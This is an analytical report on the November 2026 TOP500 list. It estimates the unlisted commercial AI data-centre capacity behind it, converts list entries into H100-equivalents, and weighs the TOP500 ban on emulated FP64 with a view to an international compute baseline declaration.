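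The Chinese machines that were submitted aren't a representative sample. Someone who judged Chinese scientific computing by LineShine, which has no accelerators, would expect machines that are strong in simulation and mediocre in AI. The unsubmitted machines may also fit that description, or it may be one of the reasons LineShine was submitted.

A government that joined an agreement would have to declare all its machines above the threshold, including those it had good reasons to keep secret. China's record suggests that it would be reluctant to do so if other parties could use the declaration to choose targets for sanctions, so the rules on who may see the data, and for what purpose, would be very important. Outside evidence would still be useful, because a Chinese declaration that left out OceanLight would contradict a prize-winning paper that gives the machine's core count.

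## Finding the commercial AI clusters that are not listed

American technology companies leave far more computing capacity off the TOP500 than Chinese laboratories do, although they are free to submit it. Their largest clusters are easier to find than OceanLight. A site that uses as much electricity as a city is visible in satellite images, and in the United States its owner needs permits from local authorities.

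### The size of the gap

The most detailed public count comes from the research organisation Epoch AI, whose tracker covered 96 large AI data centres in late 2026. Their combined IT power, the most their computing equipment can draw excluding cooling, was 15.1 gigawatts. ITPro puts their capacity in November at 15.8 million H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips needed to match their AI throughput, which Epoch measures in 8-bit arithmetic.

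Nine of the ten fastest machines on the TOP500 have a power figure, and together they draw 205 megawatts. The tracked AI sites have a power capacity about 74 times as large (own arithmetic). The comparison is rough because the TOP500 records power drawn during a benchmark run, while Epoch estimates the maximum, and data centres use only 60 to 80 percent of their maximum on average.

The table shows the five sites with the most computing capacity, according to Epoch. The last column is our own calculation. Google's site is not among the five largest by power, so its power must be below the 473 megawatts of the fifth largest.

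| Site | Owner | IT power (megawatts) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 946 | 1,112,000 | 1,175 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,237 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 | 789 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 | 1,209 |
| Pryor (North) | Google | below 473 | 637,000 | over 1,340 |

None of them is in the TOP500's top ten. Colossus 2 and Stargate Abilene, which Oracle runs for OpenAI, total 2.131 million H100-equivalents. ITPro gives 2,120,369, which is more precise than Epoch claims to be and presumably comes from a slightly different version of Epoch's tracker. Epoch revises the tracker often, and another copy of its page has 99 sites and 15.7 gigawatts.

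Even this tracker probably misses about half of the world's AI computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates its coverage at 46 percent on 3 December 2026, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. If the figure of 15.8 million H100-equivalents is right, the world total would be about 34 million, with a range of 20 to 53 million (own arithmetic). Tom's Hardware correctly writes that the world's installed capacity exceeds 15 million, but the total is probably more than twice that.

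The tracker began with 13 American sites, which had about 15 percent of the capacity delivered worldwide (Epoch AI, *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*). By September 2026 it covered 86 sites and an estimated 44 percent (Epoch AI, *AI data centers*). The next ten sites added only two percentage points, partly because the world total was also growing and probably also because the largest sites were already included.

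*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Konstantin Pilz, James Sanders, Robi Rahman and Lennart Heim, presents an earlier dataset of about 500 machines, covering an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputing performance. Despite this partial coverage, it showed that the top of the TOP500 was incomplete. Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026) notes that the study found Colossus, the predecessor of Colossus 2, was probably already more powerful than El Capitan.

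### Counting from satellite images

Epoch's researchers usually hear about a site from a company announcement, a news report or social media, or come across it while looking for another one. A search for a Meta data centre turned up two sites that belong to Amazon and Microsoft. When they know only the county, they search satellite images of it. They found Amazon's buildings in Madison County, Mississippi, by looking for freshly cleared land and comparing the buildings on it with an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana.

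Unlike a warehouse, an AI data centre has cooling units around it or on its roof, a row of backup generators and an electrical substation nearby. The cooling units are the most useful for estimating size, because nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat that has to leave the building. Researchers count the units and their fans, use product specifications to estimate how much heat each can remove, and from that estimate how much power the computers use.

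A Google building in Omaha has seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, which gives an estimated cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit for the building lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to 211.7 megawatts (own arithmetic). The method can also produce large errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers at first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

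Permits and company statements provide a check on estimates of a site's power capacity. In the United States, an owner normally needs an air-quality permit for diesel generators, and the application lists their number and capacity. Six estimates of the power capacity of each building at Stargate Abilene ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts including cooling, and the researchers settled on 147.

The number of chips is harder to estimate than the power. Companies sometimes publish it, but usually the researchers have to assume that a building contains the chips its owner was buying about three months before it opened. They then divide the building's power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and the network. Colossus 2 has about 50 percent more H100-equivalents per megawatt than New Carlisle (own arithmetic), so an estimate of a site's AI throughput can be far off if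 it assumes the wrong chip, even when the site's power is known exactly.

Epoch expects 80 percent of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For an estimate of 100 megawatts, the true value could therefore be 71 or 140. The cooling model's estimates were between 77 and 118 percent of the reference values, but the researchers had used those same values to adjust the model, so this is a weaker test than a comparison with independent values.

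The method misses some sites. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside and can hold tens of thousands of its Trainium chips. Data centres under 100 megawatts attract less news coverage, and in many countries permits aren't online. Estimating capacity is still possible without permits. In November 2026 Epoch published an estimate that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had 7 percent of Colossus 2's capacity, or about 78,000 H100-equivalents (own arithmetic).

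Epoch's unit, the data centre, is also a problem for a limit on cluster size. Epoch treats buildings as one data centre if they have a common owner or operator and are less than about 10 kilometres apart, whether or not a network connects them. A satellite image can't show whether 100,000 chips work as one machine or as ten. An HPL run on all of them would show this, but the owners don't submit one to TOP500.

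### Counting from chip sales

Researchers can also start from the chip seller's revenue. Nvidia, which makes most of the world's AI chips, tells investors roughly what share of its data-centre revenue comes from its largest customers, usually about half. These customers are the "hyperscalers", companies that run very large data centres for themselves and for others. Financial analysts estimate how much of that revenue comes from each company. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip ownership combines these figures and compares them with each company's total investment.

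The comparison takes some judgement. Analysts had put Meta's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue at about 11 percent. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia chips would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's investment during an AI boom. The researchers found this implausible and raised the estimate to about 13 percent.

Epoch AI estimates by this method that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. The TOP500's organisers quote the 71 percent in their commentary on the November list. Epoch AI's newsletter gives "about two-thirds", up from about 60 percent, so the figure is accurate to within several points at best. The remaining owners are harder to identify. The largest of the smaller cloud companies, CoreWeave, has 850 megawatts of active data-centre capacity, according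 to Epoch AI's *FAQ*. That is about four times the combined draw of nine of the ten fastest listed supercomputers (own arithmetic).

Sales figures also overstate how many chips are in use, because a chip can sit in storage for months until a building is ready. Epoch AI estimates that between 12 and 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025, depending on whether installation takes two quarters or one. A baseline declaration would need to include the chips in storage, which neither satellites nor benchmarks can detect.

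The two methods are most useful together. Sales data show how many chips each large owner has, but not where they are, while the tracker gives addresses for about half the total. If a company has bought many more chips than its known sites can hold, inspectors know roughly how many chips to ask about.

### Microsoft's Eagle

A few commercial AI clusters are on the list, and Microsoft's Eagle is the fastest. Microsoft submitted it for the November 2023 edition, where it ranked third with the same score it has today.

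The entry doesn't list how many chips Eagle has, but the number can be calculated from its core count. According to The Next Platform, the list counts both processor cores and streaming multiprocessors, the units into which a GPU is divided. An H100 of this type has 132. One of Eagle's servers has two 48-core processors and eight H100s, so it counts as 1,152 cores. Dividing Eagle's 2,073,600 cores by 1,152 gives exactly 1,800 servers, or 14,400 H100s (own arithmetic). The same method, with 148 streaming multiprocessors per chip, gives 4,088 Nvidia B200s for SoftBank's CHIE-4.

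Microsoft bought about 485,000 H100-generation chips in 2024, according to an estimate by the research firm Omdia that Epoch cites. Eagle is equal to 3 percent of those purchases and less than 2 percent of Fairwater Atlanta's capacity (own arithmetic). Microsoft's three other machines among the first 124 on the June list are all slower than Eagle. An inventory based on the TOP500 would therefore miss nearly all of Microsoft's capacity.

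Jimmy Goodrich told Reuters that LineShine "would not crack the top five" if the hyperscalers submitted their systems. At Eagle's speed per chip, matching LineShine would take about 56,000 H100s (own arithmetic), and somewhat more in practice because large clusters lose efficiency. Microsoft bought enough chips in 2024 for eight such machines. Goodrich may well be right, but the purchases alone don't prove that five clusters of that size exist, each on a single network and with chips that are fast enough in FP64. The newest AI chips devote less of their area to FP64.

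### Why the owners stay away

Cloud companies rarely explain publicly why they don't submit systems to the TOP500, so outsiders mostly have to infer the reasons from what the companies would gain and lose by doing so.

A benchmark run takes the machine away from paying work. Eagle's run lasted about 33 minutes and used 7,900 chip-hours, worth about $24,000 at an assumed rent of $3 per chip-hour. Tuning takes much longer than the final run. If the owner of 100,000 chips spent two full days on it, they would lose about $14 million worth of computing time (own arithmetic). That is a lot for a place in a ranking, but little compared with the cost of a site like Colossus 2, which would be about $36 billion at Epoch's average of $38 billion per gigawatt (own arithmetic). An owner in a hurry to train a model may care more about losing the two days than the money.

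Secrecy explains less than one might expect about why commercial AI clusters are not listed. Epoch finds that companies seldom disclose their purchases from Nvidia, and that AI developers' contracts to rent data centres are often secret. But companies publish the size of their clusters when it suits them, and an HPL score would add little to these announcements. Elon Musk has posted about both Colossus sites, and Crusoe, a company involved in Stargate Abilene, gave the site's power capacity and number of GPUs in an annual report. In January 2024, Meta announced that it planned to buy 340,000 chips of the H100's generation that year.

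More probably, these companies have little to gain from being listed. Their customers want to know how fast a cluster trains or runs a model and what it costs, and they can't learn either from an FP64 score. This would also explain the exceptions. Microsoft, for example, sells computing time to engineers and scientists as well as AI developers, so third place on the TOP500 was useful advertising.

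Google also has a technical reason for not being listed. According to Epoch AI, it owned more AI computing capacity than any other company at the end of 2025, mainly because of TPUs, the chips it designs itself. TPUs have no circuits for FP64, and HPL's rules forbid the usual workarounds. Google could run the benchmark only on the ordinary processors that accompany the TPUs, which would give a very low score for the size of the machine. Amazon's Trainium chips also lack FP64. At least two of the five sites in the table, New Carlisle and Pryor, therefore could not produce a meaningful result even if their owners wanted to.

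The organisers' limit on machines at a vendor's own sites could be another obstacle, because Google and Amazon have kept nearly all of their own chips in their own data centres. However, the organisers don't seem to apply the limit strictly.

### The precedent of Blue Waters

The best-documented refusal came in November 2012, when the NCSA, the supercomputing centre in Illinois, kept Blue Waters off the list for reasons unrelated to commercial secrecy or FP64. HPCwire's *Blue Waters Opts Out of TOP500* (2012) called it the first open science system to opt out. In the same article, William Kramer of the NCSA said that there had been enough time to run the benchmark and that the result would have been good.

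Kramer objected to the ranking's effect on what centres buy. According to insideHPC's *Does TOP500 Even Matter?* (2012), he called LINPACK a "misleading metric" and wrote that pressure for a high rank led some centres to skew the configuration of their machines. A centre with a fixed budget can raise its score by buying more processing power and less memory or storage, even if its users need the memory more. NCSA's *Blue Waters history* adds that LINPACK tests only one characteristic of a computer and one type of application. NCSA preferred to report speeds on real scientific programs. One program sustained 2.2 petaflop/s, about a fifth of Blue Waters' stated 11.6 (own arithmetic).

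Blue Waters would have been near the top in any case. Dice Insights' *"Blue Waters" Supercomputer Lucky to be Alive* (2013) put it third, just ahead of Japan's K computer, but that ranking seems to be based on its theoretical peak. K's measured score was 10.5 petaflop/s. Blue Waters would have needed to reach about 91 percent of its peak to beat that (own arithmetic), which few machines manage, so fourth place is more likely.

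NCSA announced in a post that it would not submit Blue Waters to the TOP500 "this fall or any other time", and said that the National Science Foundation, which had paid for much of the system, agreed. NCSA also noted that many government and industry sites already stayed off the list without telling anyone, which made the list less useful as a historical record.

The organisers' clearest answer to Kramer's criticism was another benchmark. Dice Insights' *Alternative to Top500 List in the Works* (2013) reports that Kramer pointed to an alternative that Michael Heroux of Sandia National Laboratories was working on. In the same year, Heroux and Dongarra proposed HPCG, whose results the TOP500 now publishes beside its own. This partly met Kramer's criticism, but the list still ranks systems by HPL alone.

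Kramer's objection to ranking machines by one number wouldn't apply to a baseline declaration of the number of chips, the memory and the address. Such a declaration could also cover Google's TPUs, because nobody would have to run a benchmark. It wouldn't help with owners who want to keep the chip count or the customer secret.

### The record-low turnover of November 2026

The organisers link the list's missing commercial AI systems to the small number of new machines in the November edition. ITPro quotes them arguing that growth has shifted from large scientific systems to "AI factories", and adds that demand from AI companies has made memory and other components hard to get. On this view, few new machines joined the list because other buyers struggled to get components, not because the technology slowed down.

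The 71 percent that the organisers cite does not establish this. It shows who owned AI chips at the end of 2025, almost a year before the list came out. A laboratory could have a shrinking share of the world's chips and still receive every chip it ordered. Delivery times, prices and cancelled orders at supercomputing centres would be better evidence.

AI also can't explain most of the long decline in new systems. They averaged about 190 per edition until about 2012 and had fallen to 94 by June 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT. There were 45 in November 2025, according to The Next Platform, and 27 a year later. Chinese companies' withdrawal explains part of the fall between 2019 and 2025, since their bulk submissions had made up much of the earlier turnover. But it can't explain the latest drop, because hardly any Chinese machines were still entering by 2025.

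The timing of large public purchases probably contributed. The Next Platform notes that the November 2024 edition added nearly three times as much capacity as the November 2025 edition because American national laboratories were replacing their machines. The list's combined speed rose by 0.83 exaflop/s in November 2025 and by 3.75 exaflop/s in June 2026 (own arithmetic). LineShine and HPC7 supplied almost three-quarters of the June increase. Demand for AI chips was strong in both periods. The organisers describe a "mature phase in the current deployment cycle" and expect the next change at the top when another generation of machines is ready.

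A purchasing cycle is a better explanation for the lack of change in the top ten than for the lack of small newcomers. The shortage explains the lack of newcomers more convincingly, because a university that wants a 3-petaflop/s cluster has much less bargaining power than Microsoft. Still, some buyers seem to have been able to get accelerators. The number of listed machines with accelerators rose by 14 to 16 in November, depending on which June count is used, so probably more than half of the 27 new systems had them. A shortage of memory would fit this better than a shortage of accelerators alone, because it also affects ordinary servers.

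There may also be more new machines whose owners didn't enter them. The Next Platform made this point about the 45 newcomers of 2025. AI demand is a plausible main cause of the drop from 45 to 27, but the evidence is mostly that the timing fits. If turnover recovers when the next public machines arrive, while AI companies are still buying as much as they can, the purchasing cycle will look like the better explanation.

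### Why a scientific inventory needs the missing clusters

Some of the missing commercial machines are scientific, so even governments that wanted a baseline for scientific machines only couldn't leave all commercial clusters to another register. A drug company with a cluster for simulating molecules, for example, has no more reason to submit it than Google has to submit its own. Epoch's tracker wouldn't include the cluster either unless it had AI chips and was fairly large. Most of the tracked sites opened in 2024 or later, and the researchers give priority to the biggest. KAIROS, the efficient French machine near the bottom of the TOP500, draws 46 kilowatts, which is too little for a satellite to distinguish it from the rest of a university campus.

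Other machines could be in both registers. Eagle's entry gives no town, so nobody outside Microsoft can match it with a particular data centre. If inspectors combined the TOP500 with a list of AI sites, they might count Eagle's 14,400 chips twice. The same could happen with the TOP500 machines of SoftBank, Core42 and other companies that own AI data centres.

An exemption for scientific machines would also give owners a new reason to submit systems to the list. A company could run HPL on part of an AI cluster, then cite the listing as evidence that the machine is for research. The organisers would have little reason to refuse the entry, since a cluster of H100s is a general-purpose computer by their definition. Exempting only machines listed before the agreement would prevent this, but it would penalise centres that had stayed off the list for reasons like Kramer's. An inventory of AI clusters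 from the same date would be fairer, because it would record how the company described the machine before the exemption existed.

This loophole is serious because the tracked AI sites are so much larger than the top listed machines. The nine machines in the top ten with power figures together draw about 1.4 percent of the power that those AI sites could draw (own arithmetic). If AI companies had 2 percent of that capacity reclassified as scientific, they would add more power to the exempt category than those nine machines draw combined.

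## Converting list entries into AI throughput

Epoch AI counts AI sites in H100-equivalents, while the TOP500 gives FP64 speeds, so combining them in one inventory requires a conversion. This can be done by working out how many accelerators a machine has and multiplying by the manufacturer's published speed for that model. For most large machines, the TOP500 entry contains enough information to do this. Multiplying Rmax by a fixed factor doesn't work, because the ratio between a machine's AI throughput and its HPL score varies more than tenfold across the list.

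### Recovering the number of chips

An entry's core count normally includes the units inside the accelerators as well as the processor cores. Dividing it by the number of cores per accelerator, including each accelerator's share of the processor cores, gives the number of accelerators. The divisor depends on the chip and the server. For Eagle it is 144, which gives 14,400 H100s. For SoftBank's CHIE-4, whose servers have two 56-core processors for every eight B200s, it is 162, which gives 4,088 B200s.

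Dongarra gives the unit counts for two AMD models. The MI300A has 228 units and 24 processor cores in one package, 252 in total, so El Capitan's 11,340,000 cores correspond to exactly 45,000 chips. A Frontier node has 64 processor cores and four MI250X accelerators with 220 units each, 944 in total, so Frontier's 9,066,176 cores correspond to 9,604 nodes, or 38,416 accelerators (own arithmetic).

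A whole-number result is good evidence that the divisor is right, since only about one random number in 1,300 would divide evenly into CHIE-4's servers. Sometimes there is also an independent count. JUPITER, in Germany, uses Nvidia GH200s, each of which combines a 132-unit GPU with a 72-core processor. Its 4,801,344 cores make 23,536 chips, or 5,884 nodes of four (own arithmetic). Lockwood (2025), in *ISC'25 recap*, gave the same node count when JUPITER's entry still came from a run on 79 percent of the machine, so he can't have calculated it from the current core count.

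Dongarra lists 9,408 nodes for Frontier, 196 fewer than the 9,604 the division gives. But Frontier's Rpeak divided by 9,604 comes to 214.05 teraflop/s per node (own arithmetic), which agrees with the peak of 214 he lists. The entry is internally consistent, so the laboratory has probably added nodes since the lower figure was recorded.

Dividing a system's total core count by the wrong number of cores per node usually gives a fractional number of nodes. The Italian machine Leonardo has 32 processor cores and four Nvidia A100s per node. Counting 108 units per A100, as in the standard version, gives 3,932.7 nodes. Leonardo uses a custom A100 with 124 units, which gives exactly 3,456 nodes (own arithmetic). The only hint in the entry that the chip is custom is its unusual memory size of 64 gigabytes.

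Some core counts seem to leave out the accelerators altogether. Kakao's is probably one, since its hardware description lists no accelerator. If the machine uses ordinary eight-accelerator servers with two 72-core processors each, its 36,720 cores imply 255 servers and 2,040 accelerators. Its Rpeak would then be 38.6 teraflop/s per accelerator, close to the B200's 40. This is only a guess that happens to fit. But assuming B200s and including their units in the divisor would give about 221 chips, a ninth of the likely number (own arithmetic).

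Even a correct count covers only the chips in the HPL run. Lockwood, who worked on Microsoft's AI supercomputers until 2025, compares Eagle's score to the first scores of Aurora and JUPITER, which came from partly built machines. Public laboratories rerun HPL when the rest of the machine is ready, but a commercial system usually starts training a model as soon as its first large batch of chips is running. The training job then expands onto new chips as they arrive. Eagle's 14,400 chips may therefore be only the first batch.

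Dividing Rpeak by the chip's published FP64 speed is less reliable, though it seems simpler, because Rpeak per chip can differ between machines that use Nvidia GPUs of the same generation. It is 52 teraflop/s for JUPITER and 68 for ISEG2, a machine owned by the cloud company Nebius (own arithmetic).

### From chips to H100-equivalents

The second step is to multiply the number of chips by each chip's dense 16-bit peak. "Dense" excludes structured sparsity, a feature that doubles the advertised speed by skipping numbers the software has set to zero. *Ozaki Scheme II* (2025) gives 8-bit peaks of 1,979 trillion operations a second for the GH200 and 4,500 trillion for the B200. Nvidia's 16-bit peaks are half these, or about 990 and 2,250 teraflop/s. The H100 and H200 match the GH200, so one B200 counts as 2.27 H100s. AMD's datasheets give 981 teraflop/s for the MI300A and 383 for the MI250X.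 Dongarra gives 241 for LineShine's processor.

The table applies both steps to eight machines. The Rmax figures come from TOP500, and the last three columns are own arithmetic.

| Machine | Chip | Rmax (petaflop/s) | Chips | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per petaflop/s of Rmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | LX2 (processor only) | 2,198.4 | 45,360 | 11,100 | 5 |
| El Capitan | AMD MI300A | 1,809.0 | 45,000 | 44,600 | 25 |
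| Frontier | AMD MI250X | 1,353.0 | 38,416 | 14,900 | 11 |
| JUPITER | Nvidia GH200 | 1,000.0 | 23,536 | 23,500 | 24 |
| HPC7 | AMD MI300A | 571.5 | 13,736 | 13,600 | 24 |
| Eagle | Nvidia H100 | 561.2 | 14,400 | 14,400 | 26 |
| Alps | Nvidia GH200 | 434.9 | 10,400 | 10,400 | 24 |
| CHIE-4 | Nvidia B200 | 135.4 | 4,088 | 9,300 | 69 |

LineShine ranks first on the list but sixth of these eight machines by AI throughput, with a quarter of El Capitan's. CHIE-4 has a tenth of Frontier's Rmax but 63 percent of its AI throughput (own arithmetic). A government that used Rmax to decide which machines to inspect closely would rank CHIE-4 far too low.

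The MI300A and the Nvidia chips of the H100's generation all work out to about 25 H100-equivalents per petaflop/s, so a fixed factor would give a fair first estimate for them. It can still mislead for a particular machine, because Rmax also depends on how well the benchmark ran. In the data file from Meuer and colleagues, Core42's Maximus-02 has 747,520 cores, equivalent to 5,120 H200 chips, and ISEG2 has 718,848 cores, equivalent to 4,992 H200 chips. Maximus-02's Rmax is 23 percent lower, even though it has more chips (own arithmetic).

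Together the eight machines have about 142,000 H100-equivalents. That is an eighth of Epoch's estimate for the largest AI site, Colossus 2, although that estimate uses 8-bit speeds (own arithmetic).

### What the entry threshold means for AI chips

In November 2026 a machine needed an Rmax of 2.857 petaflop/s to enter the list. At Eagle's measured rate of 39 teraflop/s per chip, about 73 H100s would be enough (own arithmetic). This is a low threshold for AI, since companies train large models on thousands of such chips. But the threshold is low only for chips that are fast in FP64, and Nvidia no longer makes every new chip faster in that format.

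For years FP64 speed rose along with the rest of the chip's performance. According to The Next Platform's *Sizing Up Compute Engines For HPC Work At 64-Bit Precision*, it grew 8.3-fold between Nvidia's main chips of 2012 and 2020, and another 3.5-fold with the H100, to 33.5 teraflop/s. The H100 reaches twice that speed on its tensor cores, which are circuits built for multiplying matrices, and HPL can use them. Nvidia then gave more of the chip to low-precision circuits. The B200 has 40 teraflop/s of FP64, but its successor, the B300, has only about 1.3, according to Nvidia's specifications.

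The table shows the smallest number of each chip that could reach the threshold if HPL ran at the full FP64 peak. No real run does that, so the actual numbers would be higher. The last two columns are this report's own calculations, as is the B300's 8-bit speed, which is derived from a performance model in *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (2026).

| Nvidia chip | FP64 peak (teraflop/s) | Dense 8-bit peak (trillion operations a second) | Fewest chips to enter the list | Their AI throughput in H100-equivalents (8-bit) |
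|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 67 | 1,979 | 43 | 43 |
| B200 | 40 | 4,500 | 72 | 160 |
| B300 | 1.3 | 5,000 | 2,198 | 5,600 |
| Rubin | 33 | 17,500 | 87 | 770 |

An owner could therefore build a cluster of 2,000 B300s, with about a third of Eagle's AI throughput, and be unable to get it onto the list.

A cluster of 100,000 B300s would have an FP64 peak of 130 petaflop/s. At 80 percent of that on HPL, its Rmax would be 104 petaflop/s. Tom's Hardware counts 27 machines at 100 petaflop/s or more in the November list, so the cluster would rank between 24th and 28th. At 65 percent, its Rmax would be 85 petaflop/s and it would rank between 28th and 50th. Even at full peak, it would rank below CHIE-4, which has about 4 percent as many chips of roughly the same 16-bit speed (own arithmetic).

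Nvidia's next chip, Rubin, partly reverses the decline. Dataconomy, citing The Register, reports 33 teraflop/s of FP64 for Rubin, one teraflop/s less than the H100. That comparison leaves out the H100's tensor cores. If Rubin can't exceed 33 teraflop/s on matrix work, it has half the H100's speed for HPL. NVIDIA (2026) announced a Rubin rack with 5 petaflop/s of native FP64 and advertised it as a TOP500 supercomputer in a single rack. IT-Online reports that the system has up to 144 GPUs. That works out to about 35 teraflop/s each, which is consistent with 33 teraflop/s if the rack's total was rounded. The rack would have to reach 57 percent of its peak on HPL to enter the list (own arithmetic).

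AMD, by contrast, projects more than 200 teraflop/s of native FP64 for its coming MI430X, so 15 of them could reach the threshold, compared with more than 2,000 B300s (own arithmetic). Any treaty threshold set in FP64 speed would therefore affect owners very differently depending on which company's chips they bought. In 2025, Lockwood thought large AI training systems would most likely disappear from the top of the list, because HPL no longer measured what they could do.

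### The rule against emulated FP64

A chip with few FP64 circuits, such as the B300, can still multiply FP64 matrices quickly by doing the work in low-precision pieces. The B300's low rank depends on the TOP500's rule against HPL results obtained this way.

The best-known method, the Ozaki scheme, cuts each FP64 number into slices of a few bits, much as 1,234 can be cut into 12 hundreds and 34 units. It multiplies the slices on the fast low-precision circuits, which can handle these short numbers without rounding, then shifts the results into position and adds them. With ten slices per number, this takes 55 matrix multiplications, because the software can skip products too small to affect the result.

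A later version, Ozaki Scheme II, uses remainders instead of slices. Any whole number below 105 can be identified from its remainders after division by 3, 5 and 7; for example, only 52 leaves remainders of 1, 2 and 3. The software scales the FP64 numbers to whole numbers, multiplies their remainders for a set of small divisors, and reconstructs the full product from the results. The number of multiplications grows in proportion to the number of divisors, whereas in the first version it grows roughly with the square of the number of slices.

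The extra work is worthwhile because a B200 can do 112 times as many 8-bit operations per second as FP64 operations (own arithmetic). *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* models a version with 12 divisors that needs 37 FP8 multiplications. It gives upper limits of 1.82 times the H100's native FP64 speed for the B200 and 2.02 times for the B300, which would raise the B300 from 1.3 to 135 teraflop/s. The same model's upper limit for Rubin is 473 teraflop/s, while Nvidia publishes a figure of about 200.

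At the modelled speed, 100,000 B300s would reach 13.5 exaflop/s, six times LineShine's score. If they fell as far short of the model as Nvidia's figure for Rubin does, they would reach 5.7 exaflop/s (own arithmetic). The cluster would rank first by a wide margin with emulation, and in the twenties or lower without it.

#### What the rule bans and since when

The TOP500 rules exclude "methods that emulate floating-point arithmetic in software using integer arithmetic". The stated reason is to keep results comparable across computers. The organisers don't seem to have announced when they added this clause. An older version of the rule bans the other shortcuts but not this one.

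Lockwood's conference reports help date the ban on emulation. In June 2025 he heard many speakers discuss the Ozaki scheme, but there was no meaningful discussion of its role in the TOP500. He wrote that the organisers might start to allow emulation, so people already understood that it was not allowed. In December, Lockwood (2025) wrote in *SC'25 recap* that the rules barred the scheme. The ban was therefore in force by the end of 2025, although it may at first have rested only on the general requirement for double-precision operations.

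An explicit clause had become useful by then because emulation no longer took special expertise. *Nvidia and fp64?*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, describes FP64 emulation with 8-bit integers as a feature of Nvidia's own HPL software, so an owner could have just switched it on.

The wording leaves a possible gap, since emulation doesn't have to use integer circuits for the multiplications. *DGEMM without FP64 Arithmetic* (2025) describes a version that multiplies in FP8, a floating-point format. That version still uses integers to slice the numbers and add up the results, but a chip with some FP64 circuits could use those instead. An owner might then claim that the run involved no integer emulation. The organisers could still reject the run, because they also require about (2/3)*n*³ double-precision operations.

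#### Whether to keep it

The argument for allowing emulation is that people who need to solve a system of equations care about accuracy and time, and have no reason to care which circuits they use. Lockwood writes that the scheme can give the same answer with the same accuracy much faster, and that the rule makes little sense for current accelerators. Dan Ernst, who runs Nvidia's supercomputing products, says in Dataconomy that emulation is at least as accurate as the tensor-core hardware.

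The main argument for the rule is that HPL would gain far more from emulation than most scientific programs would. HPL consists almost entirely of multiplying large dense matrices, which is the operation the Ozaki scheme speeds up. *FP64 Performance and the Limits of Ozaki Emulation on HPC Systems* (Świrydowicz, Malaya and Wolfe, 2026) finds that such multiplication makes up only a small fraction of the FP64 work in scientific computing. It concludes that emulation is an optimisation for some programs and can't replace FP64 hardware in general.

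All three work for AMD, which is about to sell a chip with strong native FP64, while Nvidia needs emulation to make up for its weak FP64. Despite these competing interests, both sides come close to agreeing that the scheme applies to few kinds of calculation. Lockwood, who wants the rule changed, also calls the scheme over-hyped for that reason. The two sides disagree about whether HPL should represent scientific computing as a whole. It does so badly even with the rule, because most real programs have to wait for data from memory, as Lockwood points out, and HPL hardly tests that.

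Allowing emulation would make the score more useful for a baseline declaration. An emulated score depends on the low-precision circuits that AI uses, so it would follow AI throughput more closely than Rmax does now. But better software could then multiply a machine's score without any new chips, and inspectors would have trouble telling this from an expansion. Scores from before and after the change would also no longer be comparable. Keeping the rule against emulation and counting the chips separately avoids both problems.

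The people who wrote the rule no longer make the decision alone. ISC (2026) reports that the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, took over stewardship of the TOP500 in June 2026. The new steering committee includes Dongarra, Strohmaier and Simon, as well as Christine Harvey, who chairs the ACM's high-performance computing group. Lockwood hoped the handover would bring new ideas about how to rank machines.

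### HPL-MxP as a measure of AI capacity

HPL-MxP allows the low-precision shortcut that HPL forbids. Most of its work is therefore low-precision matrix multiplication, as in neural network training, so it tests the circuits that such training mostly uses. The table gives the June 2026 TOP500 results for six of the machines above. The gain is the HPL-MxP score divided by the HPL score, and the last column is this report's own calculation.

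| Machine | HPL-MxP (exaflop/s) | Gain over HPL | Share of dense 16-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | 16.7 | 9.6 | 38% |
| Frontier | 11.4 | 8.4 | 77% |
| LineShine | 7.92 | 3.6 | 72% |
| JUPITER | 7.92 | 7.9 | 34% |
| HPC7 | 4.3 | 7.5 | 32% |
| CHIE-4 | 3.3 | 24.4 | 36% |

The press release in TOP500 gives El Capitan a gain of 9.2 because it divides by the machine's newer HPL score. LineShine's processor is only four times as fast in 16-bit arithmetic as in FP64, so a gain of 3.6 is close to its maximum (own arithmetic). CHIE-4's gain of 24.4 partly reflects how slow its chips are in FP64. B300 chips are also slow in FP64, so a B300 cluster would have a far larger gain. The gain is therefore a poor guide to how useful a machine is for AI.

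The scores are more informative, but they don't match the datasheets. CHIE-4 has 63 percent of Frontier's AI throughput by datasheet but only 29 percent of its HPL-MxP score (own arithmetic). This is probably because memory and networks can't deliver data fast enough to keep the newer chips busy on this problem. SoftBank spending less time tuning the run is a less likely explanation, because El Capitan, JUPITER and HPC7, which have three different owners, also reach only about a third of their peaks. The H100-equivalents in the earlier table are therefore best read as upper limits, and they probably overstate the throughput of recent chips more than that of Frontier's.

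The number format adds another uncertainty. Lockwood reports that Japan's ABCI 3.0 ran the benchmark in both 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic and held both sixth and tenth place in November 2025. Strohmaier acknowledged that the benchmark had never specified how to treat the different formats. In June 2026 the organisers put both of ABCI's scores, 1.216 and 2.368 exaflop/s, on one line, but their table doesn't give the format for any machine. Dongarra says that LineShine used 16-bit arithmetic. If CHIE-4 used 8-bit arithmetic, it reached only 18 percent of its peak in that format (own calculation).

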